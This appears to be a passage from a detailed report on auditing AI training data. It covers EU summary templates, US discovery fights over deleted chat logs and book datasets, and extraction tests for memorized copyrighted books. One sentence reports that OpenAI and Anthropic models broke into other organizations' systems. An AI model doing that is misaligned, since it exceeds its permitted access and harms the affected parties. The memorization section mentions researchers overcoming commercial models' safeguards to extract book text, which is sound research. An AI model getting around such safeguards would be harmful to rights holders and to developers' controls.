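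| 2a | A yes-or-no answer about whether a given document is in the data | Letting authors find out whether their work is there |
| 2b | Part of the data, such as a random sample | Judging how well the data represents a population |
| 2c | All the data | Checking the claims made at every other level |

California and the EU both require only level 1. The Commission says its template should help copyright holders enforce their rights, but an author usually needs level 2a to do that. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires level 2a. The Commission's notice comes closest. It recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used protected content from a domain that isn't on the list, but providers are free to refuse.

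An auditor should therefore decide which goal the audit serves before judging a summary. A provider can fill in every box correctly without telling authors whether their books are in the data, so that omission is usually a flaw in the law. Even at level 2a, someone with access to the data would still have to check that the developer's answers are true.

### Why omissions are hard to find

Suppose a developer lists 20 datasets. An auditor can use membership inference to check that it trained on each of them. But if the developer also used a 21st dataset and left it off the list, the auditor wouldn't know to test for it. Shen and colleagues call the first property precision, meaning the developer used everything on the list, and the second recall, meaning the list includes everything the developer used. They consider recall very difficult to verify unless the auditor already has some idea of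 what is missing.

Rights holders can help check the account because each has specific works to look for. A publisher can ask about its 4,000 titles, and a newspaper can ask about its archive. No one does this for old forum posts or for books whose owners have died.

Access to the data is of limited help to an auditor because the developer chooses which files to hand over. Searching those files for exact wording can also miss a great deal, since models can reproduce passages that their training data doesn't contain word for word. A developer could exploit this by training on disguised copies that a text search would not find.

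An auditor can detect an omission by counting tokens, even without suspecting that a particular source is missing. If the training logs show a run of 6 trillion tokens and the disclosed files supply only 5.6 trillion after allowing for repeats, the developer must account for the other 400 billion. This check needs exact sizes, which the EU template doesn't require, and logs that the developer hasn't altered. Cryptographers are working on a stronger check, in which a developer commits to a dataset before training and later proves that every step used only that data. Shen and colleagues still treat this as a subject for research.

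### The AI Accountability Lab's grades

The grading method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), which splits the template into 242 small questions, such as whether the provider gave a contact address. An evaluator scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights it by importance, and a colleague checks the scores. The results feed into a transparency grade, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, which covers whether people can find, understand and act on it.

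The graders can't inspect a provider's data, so a high grade doesn't prove that its summary is true. A false answer can even raise the grade, because the graders skip questions that don't apply. A provider that falsely denied using crawlers, for example, wouldn't be graded on most of the 46 questions about crawling. Bria AI's summary earned good grades partly because the company reported using only licensed data, which requires little disclosure. Nothing suggests that Bria's answer is false, but a dishonest company could give the same one.

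In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz report finding four summaries in January 2026, plus a similar file from Microsoft. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, when the template was almost six months old. They also report that Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that month that they were still working out what the rules required, and that Mistral didn't reply. The researchers argue that if small teams can fill in the template, so can well-funded companies. This is fair for most of the form, but many of the questions about crawling didn't apply to two of their good examples, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and the Swiss model Apertus, so those summaries give little evidence of how hard the domain list is to compile.

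By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 training data summaries and thought 20 models lacked one. By early December, according to the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, it had found 80, and 46 models lacked one. The number missing had grown by a slightly larger percentage than the number found. Of the 64 summaries the lab had graded by then, 46 got a C or C+ for transparency. For usefulness, 27 got a D+ or worse, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Only one summary, from the French company Pleias, got an A+ for both.

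A missing summary is weak evidence that a developer has something to hide. Four of the 46 models listed as missing one are from IBM, which ranked first in the Transparency Index. The lab that compiled the list calls it preliminary, because outsiders can't always tell which models need their own summary. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol derives from Luna, OpenAI may not have to publish a separate summary for it, but only OpenAI knows how closely the two are related.

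### Evasion or a weak template?

Several of the faults the lab found in August break the Commission's rules. The template has boxes for the domain list and the names of crawlers, but no provider had named the sites it crawled, and Mistral and others left the crawler names blank. A company that runs a crawler knows its name, so lost records can't explain that omission. Without the name, a website's owner can't recognize the crawler in the site's logs or block it.

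Many summaries were also hard to find, although the Commission requires them to be posted in a clearly visible place. The lab came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages almost by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. Some wording was evasive in effect. For example, Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, although the template calls for a description of the measures it took.

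Other faults are less clear-cut. Most providers named Common Crawl without specifying which of its periodic snapshots they had used, so nobody can look up which pages were included. The template calls for a dataset's name and link and lists Common Crawl snapshots as an example, which suggests that providers should identify the snapshot, but doesn't explicitly require it. Google used one document for a whole family of models. Providers may do this only if the summaries would be identical and the document lists every model it covers, but the lab believes that these models differ significantly.

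The template does not require providers to name licensors or smaller datasets, or to give exact sizes, so an auditor should not count these omissions as failings by the provider.

Breaking a rule still doesn't prove that a provider meant to hide something. The lab thinks most providers are ticking boxes to get out of their obligations. Open Future suggested in December 2025 that each provider was waiting for a rival to publish first, and that providers may not want to admit they all train on much the same public web. It also predicted that complete summaries would reveal no real trade secrets because the domain lists would be nearly identical. If so, fear of lawsuits explains the blank boxes better than fear of competitors. Nobody can test the prediction until at least two large developers publish their lists.

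### Testing one summary

Microsoft's Phi-4, a small language model, received the only F in the lab's table, for usefulness. Its summary is a good test case because the grade alone would mislead an auditor.

The auditor should start by matching the document to a model and a date. Phi-4's download folder contains a file titled "Data Summary", but Blankvoort and colleagues couldn't tell whether Microsoft meant it as the legally required summary. The date matters more, because Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024 and so has until August 2027 to publish a compliant summary. Even a poor file wouldn't put Microsoft in breach before then.

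Next, the auditor goes through the template and marks each answer as complete, vague or missing, watching for words such as "may", "some" and "various". Where the file should state whether Microsoft used public data, it has the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The section on user data is missing. For transparency, the file scored 4% on public datasets, 9% on synthetic and other data, and 0% on crawled data.

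The third step is to compare the answers with other people's records. A publisher can search its server logs for the named crawler. Visits outside the stated dates, or to pages the provider says it avoids, would contradict the summary. A visit doesn't prove that the page was used to train the model. The Olmo 3 team, for example, discarded nearly all the web documents it gathered. A domain's absence from the list means little unless the logs show that the crawler took enough to put the site in the top 10%. A vendor with a contract can check whether the provider admitted to using private datasets.

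Auditors can also use lawsuits to decide what to look for. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the lab found no scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. The lawsuit gives an auditor a specific domain to ask about, though it doesn't prove the scraping.

A publisher can't make much progress with the Phi-4 file because it gives no usable answers about crawling. Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4, however, describes its synthetic data at length and identifies GPT-4 as the model's teacher. A company trying to hide its use of GPT-4 would be unlikely to publish that, so the file's poor answers on synthetic data look more like carelessness than concealment.

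The auditor can then ask for the missing items one by one, since a narrow question is harder to answer with generalities. A letter to Microsoft might request:

- confirmation of whether the file is its summary under Article 53(1)(d), and which versions of Phi-4 it covers
- the name and link of each large public dataset, with the snapshot for any Common Crawl data
- the name of each crawler, its dates of use and the list of top domains
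- a yes or no on whether it trained on users' chats, and another on data from its other services
- the names of all the models that generated synthetic data
- a reason for anything it can no longer find.

If Microsoft replied in full, the auditor could then test whether the answers are true. If it refused, the auditor would record the refusal and the reason given, but couldn't yet call it a breach. By December 2026 Microsoft had published summaries for several older Phi models well before their deadline, which is some evidence that it is not trying to avoid the duty.

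### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and order corrections. For a missing or inadequate summary, it can seek a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit matters most for young companies, since it applies to any provider with annual turnover below €500 million.

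The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that week. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said these companies had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores such a request gets another, and can then be fined for not answering. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

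Some of the most advanced developers also received questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models. In October, Virkkunen revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests on the same subjects after their models broke into other organizations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. These may be the August requests, with the recipients now named. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the break-ins.

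In early December the AI Accountability Lab said the investigation into training summaries was still under way, and it mentioned no fines. The AI Office has opened a tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers, so a publisher whose server logs contradict a summary can report the discrepancy. But the Commission has said that the Office will not check whether a provider used particular works, so a summary may pass review and still omit the dataset a rights holder is looking for.

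## Recovering records that were withheld, deleted or never made

A developer can respond to a public disclosure rule in general terms and keep its files private. In a US lawsuit, the other side can demand those files and question staff under oath. Much of what outsiders know about how large developers gathered books and news articles comes from such lawsuits.

### What a court can compel

In the US, parties must keep relevant evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit. They usually do this through a litigation hold, an internal instruction that suspends routine deletion. A judge can also issue a preservation order, which makes clear that a party must keep a particular kind of record.

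A judge can order supervised inspection when the material is too large or too sensitive to hand over. In the copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, the company set up laptops in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search its training data. News Plaintiffs (2026), the joint name of The New York Times, the Daily News and other publishers, reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also said that OpenAI's engineers erased the experts' programs and search results from one machine in November 2024. OpenAI answers in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that The Times had requested a change to the machine and had been saving its searches on a temporary drive, so it only had to run them again. An auditor in the same position should arrange to store search results where the developer can't wipe them.

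Depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, can supply information that nobody recorded. A company being deposed must choose someone to speak for it on listed topics and prepare that person to answer. OpenAI told the publishers that it had no documents explaining every field in its chat logs, so the publishers had to get the explanation from its staff.

Courts can sometimes also obtain a company's messages with its lawyers. Attorney-client privilege normally protects these messages, but a company can lose that privilege by relying on the legal advice in its defence or by revealing part of the advice. The messages may be the only record of why the company deleted something.

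Recovering these records is slow and expensive. The publishers count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences before they asked for sanctions against OpenAI.

### When a court assumes the worst

An adverse inference is an assumption that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to keep it. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies only if the party had a duty to keep the record for a lawsuit and failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and if nobody can restore or replace the record.

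If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order only measures that repair the harm, such as barring the party that lost the records from relying on what is left of the same data. The judge must also find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the records before telling the jury to presume they were unfavourable, and even gross carelessness is not enough.

The federal appeals court in New York held in 2025 that the other side only has to show that this intent is more likely than not. But direct evidence of intent is rare, so judges infer it from the circumstances. Suppose a developer's system deletes chat logs after 30 days and nobody turns off the deletion when the developer is sued. The staff may have wanted the logs gone, misunderstood their duty to keep them or forgotten about it, and the deletion records would look the same in each case. Judges in New York have also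 differed on when to infer intent. One was willing to infer it when bad faith was the only credible explanation for the loss, while another accepted that a court may infer it even when the party has a credible explanation.

Under Rule 37(b), a judge can sanction a party for disobeying a court order without finding bad faith, although bad faith affects how severe the sanctions are. A clear order obtained early can therefore spare a claimant a long argument about intent.

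Rule 37(e) doesn't help with records that never existed. A developer that never logged its downloads hasn't lost any records, so a claimant needs another law that required the log, or a presumption like those in tax law.

### Chat logs and search tools at OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The publishers in the case wanted to know which of their articles OpenAI had used for training and how often ChatGPT repeated them to users. In July 2026, they asked the court to sanction OpenAI for hiding its ability to search for this evidence and for deleting some of it. They did not seek sanctions against Microsoft, according to The New York Times (2026).

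In September 2024, OpenAI told Magistrate Judge Ona Wang that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently, and she ordered the San Francisco inspection. In May 2025, an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, swore that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of chat logs for specific content. The publishers say that OpenAI had already built tools for both kinds of search in Project Giraffe, an internal effort to stop its models from repeating copyrighted text. They say that by June 2023 the project held 78 million ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed.

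The publishers first saw the name "Giraffe" in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email. In February 2025 they wrote to OpenAI about datasets they had found in a project document and a directory of source code. OpenAI replied that the tool didn't fit the publishers' request. The publishers questioned Monaco in January 2026, but Wang found that he was poorly prepared and that OpenAI's lawyers had obstructed the questioning, so she ordered a second deposition. In April 2026, 22 months after the publishers first saw the name and after the period for gathering evidence had ended, Monaco gave the testimony used in the sanctions motion.

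The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed billions of ChatGPT conversations, including chats that users had deleted, and nearly all the logs from the interface that businesses use to build on its models. They had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted a sample of 20 million. Before OpenAI handed the sample over, it replaced just over a million conversations that it had since deleted and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Together, these made up about 9% of the sample, slightly less than the 10% that the publishers claim. The first version of the sample had 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it unusable.

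In the Associated Press's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson calls the allegations "blatantly false". OpenAI filed its opposition in mid-August. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It also said it had spent millions of dollars producing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued the publishers were presenting routine discovery practices as misconduct.

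As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. In March, Wang put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions but ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against repeated text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). On 4 September, OpenAI asked the judge to decide the case on its merits without a trial, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

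The publishers' evidence on the search tools looks stronger than their evidence on the deletions. OpenAI can argue that a tool for studying selected chats is not a tool for searching all of them, and in February 2026 it told the court that Giraffe addressed a different but closely related question. That defence is harder to apply to Monaco's sworn statement, which covered any large dataset of logs. But most of his later testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion, so outsiders can't check whether he contradicted himself as plainly as the publishers say.

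The deletion claim has several weak points under Rule 37(e). OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations, but it retrieved the sample of 20 million from compressed storage, so those records still exist, though they are hard to search. Wang (2025) recalls in *Order* that she refused in January 2025 to require "wholesale preservation" of the logs, and some of the deletions took place after that. Her refusal didn't cancel OpenAI's ordinary duty to keep evidence, but it makes intent harder to prove for the months that followed.

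The publishers have a stronger case for the period after 13 May 2025, when Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete. They say Monaco admitted that OpenAI considered how to comply, decided it would be difficult and took no steps. If that is accurate, Rule 37(b) applies whatever OpenAI's motive was. The 78 million Giraffe conversations can't fully replace the deleted logs, because they contain no chats in which ChatGPT looked up a live web page to answer a question, and the publishers are suing over those too.

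The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample of 20 million chats. Barring it would repair much of the harm from the missing chats. They also want a finding that the full logs would show "substantial and systematic" copying. That finding would decide one of the main disputed facts in the case, so they would need much better proof of what OpenAI did and why.

The publishers also asked for some things late. They named the models' outputs in a preservation letter of January 2024 but did not seek an order to keep the logs until a year later. They needed to question OpenAI's witness on the datasets before negotiating the sample, since his answers might have made it unnecessary.

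### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

In the summer of 2022, OpenAI deleted everything it had downloaded from the pirate library LibGen, according to Class Plaintiffs' *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), a brief filed by authors suing the company. The deleted files included two training datasets known publicly as Books1 and Books2, which the plaintiffs say staff called LibGen1 and LibGen2. The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI consulted its in-house lawyers and outside litigation lawyers before deleting the files. OpenAI told the plaintiffs in March 2024 that the data was gone.

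OpenAI first said it had deleted the datasets because of "non-use". When the authors suing it asked for details, it said its reasons were privileged, then changed its position several times, according to an order by Judge Wang quoted in Legal Reader. In October 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to produce most of its employees' messages about the deletion. In November, Wang ordered it to produce its communications with in-house lawyers and the references to LibGen it had redacted, according to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI desperate to avoid explaining why it deleted pirated book datasets*. She reasoned that OpenAI could not give a reason for the deletion and then claim that reason was privileged. *OpenAI Must Share Communications, Testify on Pirated Datasets* (Hershberger, 2025) reported that OpenAI also had to testify about the deletion.

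The court does not appear to have decided whether the deletion was wrongful. In July 2026 the authors still planned to file their own motion over the lost data. To win an adverse inference, they must show that OpenAI could foresee litigation in 2022, a year before anyone sued it for copyright infringement. The involvement of litigation lawyers suggests that it could, but companies also consult such lawyers to avoid lawsuits.

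OpenAI says these are the only training datasets it has ever deleted. If it routinely deleted unused data, it should have deleted other old datasets too. But a company that realizes it holds pirated books has a lawful reason to delete them. It could still preserve the evidence by keeping a list of titles, file sizes and hashes, or by leaving one sealed copy with its outside lawyers.

The messages may matter more to the authors than the files. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* quotes David Schultz, a professor at Hamline University, who expects the messages to reveal "state of mind". State of mind affects damages because the $150,000 maximum per work applies only to wilful infringement. The download records also matter because the court has allowed claims over the downloading itself to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shake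 Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025).

Some of the people who might explain the early datasets left OpenAI long before the lawsuit. In November 2025, the authors suing OpenAI asked for the files of Jack Clark and Daniela Amodei, who had left the company in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Authors Suing OpenAI Over ChatGPT Want Anthropic Founders' Files* (2025). By then the authors had known for 20 months that the datasets were gone.

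### Copyright notices and downloaded books at Meta

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over Meta's use of pirated books to train its Llama models. They alleged that Meta had stripped copyright notices from the books to hide where its training data came from. They also accused it of sharing pirated books while downloading them by torrent, a method in which users pass pieces of a file to one another. They cited an internal message about avoiding Facebook's servers so that nobody could trace the downloads to those servers.

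US law forbids removing a copyright notice only when the person doing it knows, or has reason to know, that this will help or conceal an infringement. In March 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let such a claim against Meta proceed. He found a reasonable, though not especially strong, inference that Meta removed the notices to stop Llama from printing them and revealing its sources. The removal could also be innocent, since developers routinely strip out boilerplate that appears in thousands of files.

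Meta's main defence was that training on the books was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. Chhabria agreed on 25 June 2025, but only because these thirteen authors had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence of harm to their market. Two days later he rejected the claim about copyright notices, reasoning that if the training was lawful, Meta had no infringement to conceal. The claim failed on this point of law even though the filtering code could show that Meta removed the notices.

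Meta denied sharing the books and said it had taken steps to prevent uploads, and the June 2025 rulings left that claim undecided. Torrent settings and network logs are the best evidence of whether it uploaded them, because they can show whether a machine sent data as well as received it. The plaintiffs complained that Meta had produced some of its most damaging documents only around the close of fact discovery in December 2024, and Chhabria let them add the new claims the following month. He also refused Meta's request to keep some material under seal, saying Meta was trying to avoid bad publicity rather than protect business secrets.

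### The privacy cost of keeping everything

Wang's order of May 2025 covered conversations that users had deleted. Most of those users had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and some had presumably deleted their chats because they contained medical, legal or personal secrets. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Order* (2025), OpenAI argued that it already held tens of billions of conversations and that the few it deleted could add little. The publishers replied that deleted chats might differ from the rest. Someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall, for example, might be more likely to delete the conversation.

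In October 2025 Wang allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion but required it to keep the logs it had already saved, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI now says it "restored our users' control" over their chats, which is hard to reconcile with the publishers' claim that it took no steps to obey the order. If OpenAI never kept the chats, the order did little to reduce its users' privacy.

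The two sides then fought over whether OpenAI had to produce all 20 million conversations. Willison (2025) quotes a letter in which OpenAI compared the demand to searching the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. OpenAI offered to pick out the relevant chats itself. News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to produce the whole sample. OpenAI had relied on a wiretap case, but Stein considered the privacy interest weaker here because users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations.

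According to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, OpenAI removed identifying details before the publishers' experts could search the logs, and the experts could not copy or print irrelevant ones. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out temporary, deleted and business chats, and that it is unclear how well OpenAI removed the personal details. People often describe their jobs, families and illnesses in chats, so removing names may not be enough to hide who they are.

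OpenAI's objection deserves weight even if the company also had a selfish reason to raise it. Keeping a random sample is much less intrusive than keeping everything, and it can often answer the question. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduces a news article, a sample of 20 million should contain about 200 such conversations, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 14%. A smaller sample would do if the copying were more common.

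With a search tool, a developer can reduce the intrusion further by keeping only the matching chats and letting the rest expire. On 16 January 2025, OpenAI told the court in writing that it had no existing way to save only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work. At a hearing six days later, Wang asked about separating or anonymizing the logs. If Giraffe could have isolated even some of the relevant conversations, telling the court about it might have allowed a narrower order in May. An auditor should find out what the developer can search before asking it to keep everything.

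### What to name in a first preservation letter

| Record | Details to request | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset manifests | Files, sizes, sources and hashes, with every internal name, including for deleted datasets | Books1 was LibGen1 inside OpenAI |
| Download logs | Dates, machines, accounts, torrent settings and data sent as well as received | They bear on whether Meta shared books |
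| Filtering code | Every version, with comments and related messages | It can show what Meta removed from the books |
| Deletion tickets | Who requested and approved each deletion, when and why | OpenAI kept changing its account of its reasons |
| Search tools | What each tool can search, when staff used it and what they found | OpenAI's tools surfaced late |
| Output logs | A random sample frozen at once, and the deletion settings | OpenAI replaced part of the agreed sample |

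The letter should describe these records by their function, because outsiders rarely know a developer's project names. It should also avoid questions that a developer can answer too literally. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no tool that could search for "News Plaintiffs' intellectual property". That may be true of any tool, since software can search for text but can't determine who owns it. An auditor would do better to ask for every tool that can search any part of the training data or logs.

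The letter should also ask the developer to name the staff who built each dataset, including those who have left, and to preserve their accounts. The claimant should set a deadline of perhaps two weeks for written confirmation that routine deletion has stopped, and go to court promptly if none arrives. The claimant also has a duty to preserve its own records. OpenAI, for example, accuses The Times of deleting evidence of the newspaper's use of OpenAI's models.

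An auditor who isn't part of a lawsuit can't rely on Rule 37. Unless a statute already requires the developer to keep the records, the auditor should list the same records in the audit contract and have the developer preserve them before the first request for documents.

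## Testing for memorized text when the system filters its outputs

An auditor who can't get a developer's records can still test the finished model. If a chatbot reproduces several pages of a novel, those pages were almost certainly in its training data. But the auditor of a commercial system usually sees only what the developer's filters let through, so a test may find nothing because the filters blocked the memorized text.

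### Measuring extraction

In the usual test, the auditor picks a 100-token passage that they know or suspect was in the training data. They give the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and check whether it continues with the other 50 (the suffix) word for word. Fifty tokens are about 37 English words, and researchers generally treat that as the shortest match that can support a claim of extraction.

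Shorter matches are unreliable because a good model can guess them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an earlier model from Olmo 3's developer, and 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after its training data ended. When the suffixes were 10 tokens long, the model completed 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.84% of the others, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was guessing. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the 0.04% turned out to be text the model had seen in training.

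The prompt also mustn't contain the text being tested. A chatbot will repeat the first line of a novel if someone types the line and asks for it back. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 repeated passages given in the prompt equally well whether or not it had trained on them.

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the passage on one attempt and something else on the next. Let p be the chance that a single attempt produces the suffix. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

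1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt produces the passage, is 0.01. In 100 attempts, the auditor has a 63% chance of seeing the passage at least once. Now suppose the developer adds a layer that refuses 49 requests in 50, at random. The chance per attempt falls to 0.0002, and the chance over 100 attempts falls to 2%, although the weights haven't changed. On average, only two of the 100 requests get past the filter, so the auditor would need about 5,000 attempts to get back to 63%.

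Failing to extract a passage through an output filter is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it. If the filter let through 2% of requests and the model recited the passage every time, 100 attempts would still produce no recitation about 13% of the time (0.98^100). A filter that recognizes the passage may block it every time, however many attempts the auditor makes. An audit report should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers, because 98 refusals and two wrong answers include only two failures to recite.

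### Books stored in open models

With an open model, the auditor can calculate p without repeated attempts by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to the 50 tokens in the suffix. The result is usually tiny. Even if the model gives each token a 90% chance, p is only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. They started a new test every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 tests for a book as short as *The Great Gatsby*.

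Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It produced a near-perfect copy of the entire Harry Potter book when given only the opening words of the first chapter. An auditor therefore can't infer much about one book from a test of another. The researchers note that this variation makes class actions harder, because authors in the same class may have very different evidence.

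The 0.1% threshold is cautious and misses a lot of memorized text. In their 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues instead set a threshold for each book in the training data using a control, a book by the same author published after the model's training data ended. The highest score in the control became the threshold. They first had to remove old quotations from the controls. The control for *The Hunger Games*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had probably seen. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

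Much of that text will never appear in an answer. The highest of these thresholds was a probability of 10^-21. Someone sending 1,000 requests a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage that unlikely. A user could expect to extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 attempts. An audit report should therefore give both the amount of text the weights contain and the amount a customer could realistically extract.

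### Extraction from commercial systems

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They gave each system a short opening from a book and had it produce the rest. They calculated near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that the system reproduced in order, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their best-known result, for the first Harry Potter novel.

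| System | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the run | Had to overcome safeguards first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

This book was an extreme case. The researchers tried 13 books, most of them chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, and most experiments still recovered 10% or less of the book. The method failed on all four systems for a novel published in July 2025, as it should have, because their training data ended before then.

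The table doesn't rank the systems by how much they memorized, because the researchers used different settings for each one and mostly reported the best run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, and a more intensive round of tests recovered more text from it. Its 4% is therefore a minimum, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these tests how much more it memorized.

Refusals alone can lower such a score substantially, as an experiment with a small open model shows. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on five public-domain novels until it could recite parts of them, then compared three ways of stopping the recitation. One was a detector that monitored the model's internal state and triggered a refusal when copying looked likely. It cut verbatim recall by 89% but left the model's weights unchanged, so switching it off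 would bring the recitations back. It also refused 84% of requests to describe events in the novels.

Training a model to act as an assistant can hide memorized text in a similar way. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The base model, which lacks this training, reproduced book passages of up to 2,680 words. The assistant version reproduced far less, but further fine-tuning brought much of the text back. An auditor who tests only the assistant could easily conclude that the model never stored the books.

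### How an auditor can overstate memorization

The main claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* is much more contentious. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books left out of the fine-tuning, and reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of these books.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure is invalid. It counts every run of five or more words that an output shares with any part of the book, when the accepted minimum is about 37. Cooper gives the invented example "two cups on the table", which any novelist might write. The researchers also generated 100 outputs for every excerpt, about 100 times as much text as the book contains, and pooled the matches. In 24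 of the 243 results, they reported coverage of 20–51% although no single output contained a run of more than 20 words from its excerpt.

Cooper's second objection is that the prompts leaked the answers. The summaries gave the model the characters, the events and their order, and sometimes exact phrases. Liu and colleagues discarded five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a model could still build a matching sentence from shorter runs. Cooper also points out that Liu and colleagues never ran the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how high the score can get on text the models could not have memorized.

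Cooper co-wrote all three of the other extraction studies, which use rival measures, but anyone can check these objections against the published code. Cooper disputes how much memorized text this experiment found, but accepts that the longest passages, up to about 460 words, are genuine extraction. Cooper also thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal a lot of memorized text.

Liu and colleagues don't appear to have published a separate reply, but a revised version of their paper, dated 6 November 2026, addresses some of the objections. It reports match lengths. In the tests on authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, matches of five to nine words made up about three quarters of the coverage. The researchers also added a baseline for chance by comparing a book with outputs written for an unrelated book. The average score was 11.1%, compared with 35.2% and 48.5% in the two main sets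 of tests, so chance could account for roughly a quarter to a third of the average result.

That baseline can't measure leakage, because its prompts summarized a different book from the one scored. The revised paper tests for leakage separately and finds that the overlap between a summary and its excerpt barely predicts the longest match. But Cooper was concerned about the short matches. The best test would still be to run the whole procedure on a book published after training.

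Cooper went public because people preparing lawsuits wanted to cite the paper. An auditor whose evidence may end up in court has the same reason to be careful. A report that overstates coverage is easy for the developer to attack, and the overstatement may discredit the long passages that do show copying. A safer report would lead with the longest passages and give the full range of match lengths, along with the score for a control book.

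### Membership inference

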